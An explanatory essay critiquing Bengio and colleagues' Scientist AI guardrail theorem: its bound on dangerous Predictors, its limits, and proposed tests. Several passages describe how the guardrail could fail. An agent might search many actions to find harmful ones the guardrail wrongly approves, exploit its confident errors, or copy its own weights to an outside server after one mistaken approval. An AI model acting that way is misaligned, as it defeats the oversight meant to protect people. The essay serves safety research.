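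Bengio and colleagues present 10^−20,000 as an illustration and say the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. R_shell is the actual share of dangerous Predictors, including any whose errors have a common cause. Bengio and colleagues argue that an error this widespread would worsen the training score and make the Predictor contradict itself on paraphrases and related questions.

How much the error worsened the score would depend on how often training asked about the subject. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of training questions to be about safety but do not specify the size. If it were 1%, and 1% of those questions were about emotional manipulation, the error would affect one training question in 10,000 and hardly change the average score. A Predictor that underestimated all slow harms could also be quite consistent, because its answers to related questions would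 be wrong in the same way. Multiplying 10,000 small probabilities is therefore not a sound way to estimate the dangerous share, though that share might still be tiny.

### Harms that need few errors

Some harms need only one wrong approval. If three errors are enough and each has a 1% probability, even independent errors give a share of 10^−6, and a C_bad of a million makes the bound useless.

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says the argument is not an absolute guarantee and does not cover honest one-off mistakes or deliberate misuse. LawZero is open about these limits, but they exclude many cases that a guardrail would face. Bengio and colleagues count a system copying its own weights to an outside server among the harms that need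 many coordinated errors. But if the Predictor were guarding an AI agent that already had access to both the weights and the internet, approving one command might be enough to let the agent copy them.

### When the posterior itself is wrong

The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses P_n to determine what would cause harm. Suppose an answer actually raises the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.20, but the data contain no sign of this, so the probability under P_n stays at 0.01. A Predictor that matched P_n would release the answer and would not count as dangerous under the theorem. A prior that gave the true explanation a very low probability could have the same effect, because P_n might still underestimate the harm after a great deal of data.

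Bengio and colleagues ask for a neutral prior but say their theorems do not settle whether P_n would recognise the relevant dangers. They do address the case in which P_n explains the data partly by a hidden malicious agent. They argue that P_n would then also predict the harm the agent would do, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. People could also find the agent by querying Q for explanations of the data. This is a good reply when the malicious agent is part of the explanation, but it doesn't help when P_n has missed a danger.

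### Agents built on the Predictor

A system can act on Q's predictions even if Q has no goals. Bengio described the basic method on the podcast. A program lists possible actions, uses Q to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely, and picks the best. The theorem covers a single Predictor behind a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues leave agents built this way, and groups of interacting Predictors, to future work.

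Agents make the guardrail's errors more dangerous because they search through many possible actions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that considers 100,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass, and if those ten also look best for its goal, it will choose one of them. This can happen even if Q's errors are random and uncoordinated, because the agent's search finds the harmful actions that pass.

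Bengio recognises this danger and says no guardrail can withstand an agent trained to defeat it. He proposes using one network for both the agent and the guardrail, and training it so that the agent does not exploit questions on which the guardrail is uncertain. This should help with errors the network can recognise, but it would not stop the agent from exploiting a wrong answer that the network gives with high confidence.

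*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay about the 2025 design, points out that the answers could lead people to build agents. If someone asked how to cure cancer, the steps might include building an AI agent to do the research. The guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if its designers had listed the likely result as a harm and Q predicted that result.

The essay also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what without taking actions or making causal assumptions. This matters for the guardrail, which has to predict what releasing an answer would cause. A reader replied that some assumptions are easy to make, such as that causes generally come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues build the order of events into their causal models, and their data would include the results of experiments people have run. But few of those experiments would show what happens when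 a Scientist AI releases a forecast.

The scaffold can also introduce goals when it chooses among several forecasts that would each come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes reporting a set of forecasts instead of choosing one.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) describes the Scientist AI as one useful component of a safe system and calls for independent verification and operational controls around it. That seems right, since a check that did not rely on Q could catch errors that affect both Q's answers and its harm estimates. In April, before the theorem came out, the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, summarised two broader criticisms: that the approach would be less sound in practice than in theory, and that it might arrive too late to matter because frontier AI is advancing quickly.

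### How to test the argument

Bengio and colleagues propose a test that could prove them wrong. Researchers would create many networks with random weights, train many Predictors, and record their training scores. They would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of scores, especially those where training usually ends. If a large share of the Predictors in a band were dangerous, R_shell could not be small.

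Finding a single dangerous Predictor would not disprove the theorem, which allows a few to exist. A clever search might find one even if it were the only one in a trillion, so researchers would have to estimate the share of dangerous Predictors from random samples. Drawing random weights would not work for the bands with the best scores, because almost none would predict well enough. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to sample rare states.

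A simpler test would be to train many small Predictors and count the dangerous ones. This would directly estimate the probability of training a dangerous Predictor, which the theorem limits. If 3,000 training runs produced no dangerous Predictors, researchers could be 95% confident that the probability was below about one in 1,000. They could not confirm a probability below one in a billion this way, because that would take about three billion runs. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute their claim but cannot establish it.

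They also suggest a test for C_bad, which is to compare Predictors with similar training scores and see whether anything that affects training, such as the size of the next adjustment to the weights, predicts which ones are dangerous. If something does, training could be favouring dangerous Predictors by accident.

To run any of these tests, researchers must know which Predictors are dangerous, and the definition of "dangerous" depends on P_n. They would therefore need small artificial worlds in which a computer can calculate P_n. They could also deliberately give some of the Predictors in these worlds a shared blind spot, then measure how much the blind spot worsened the training score and whether further training removed it.
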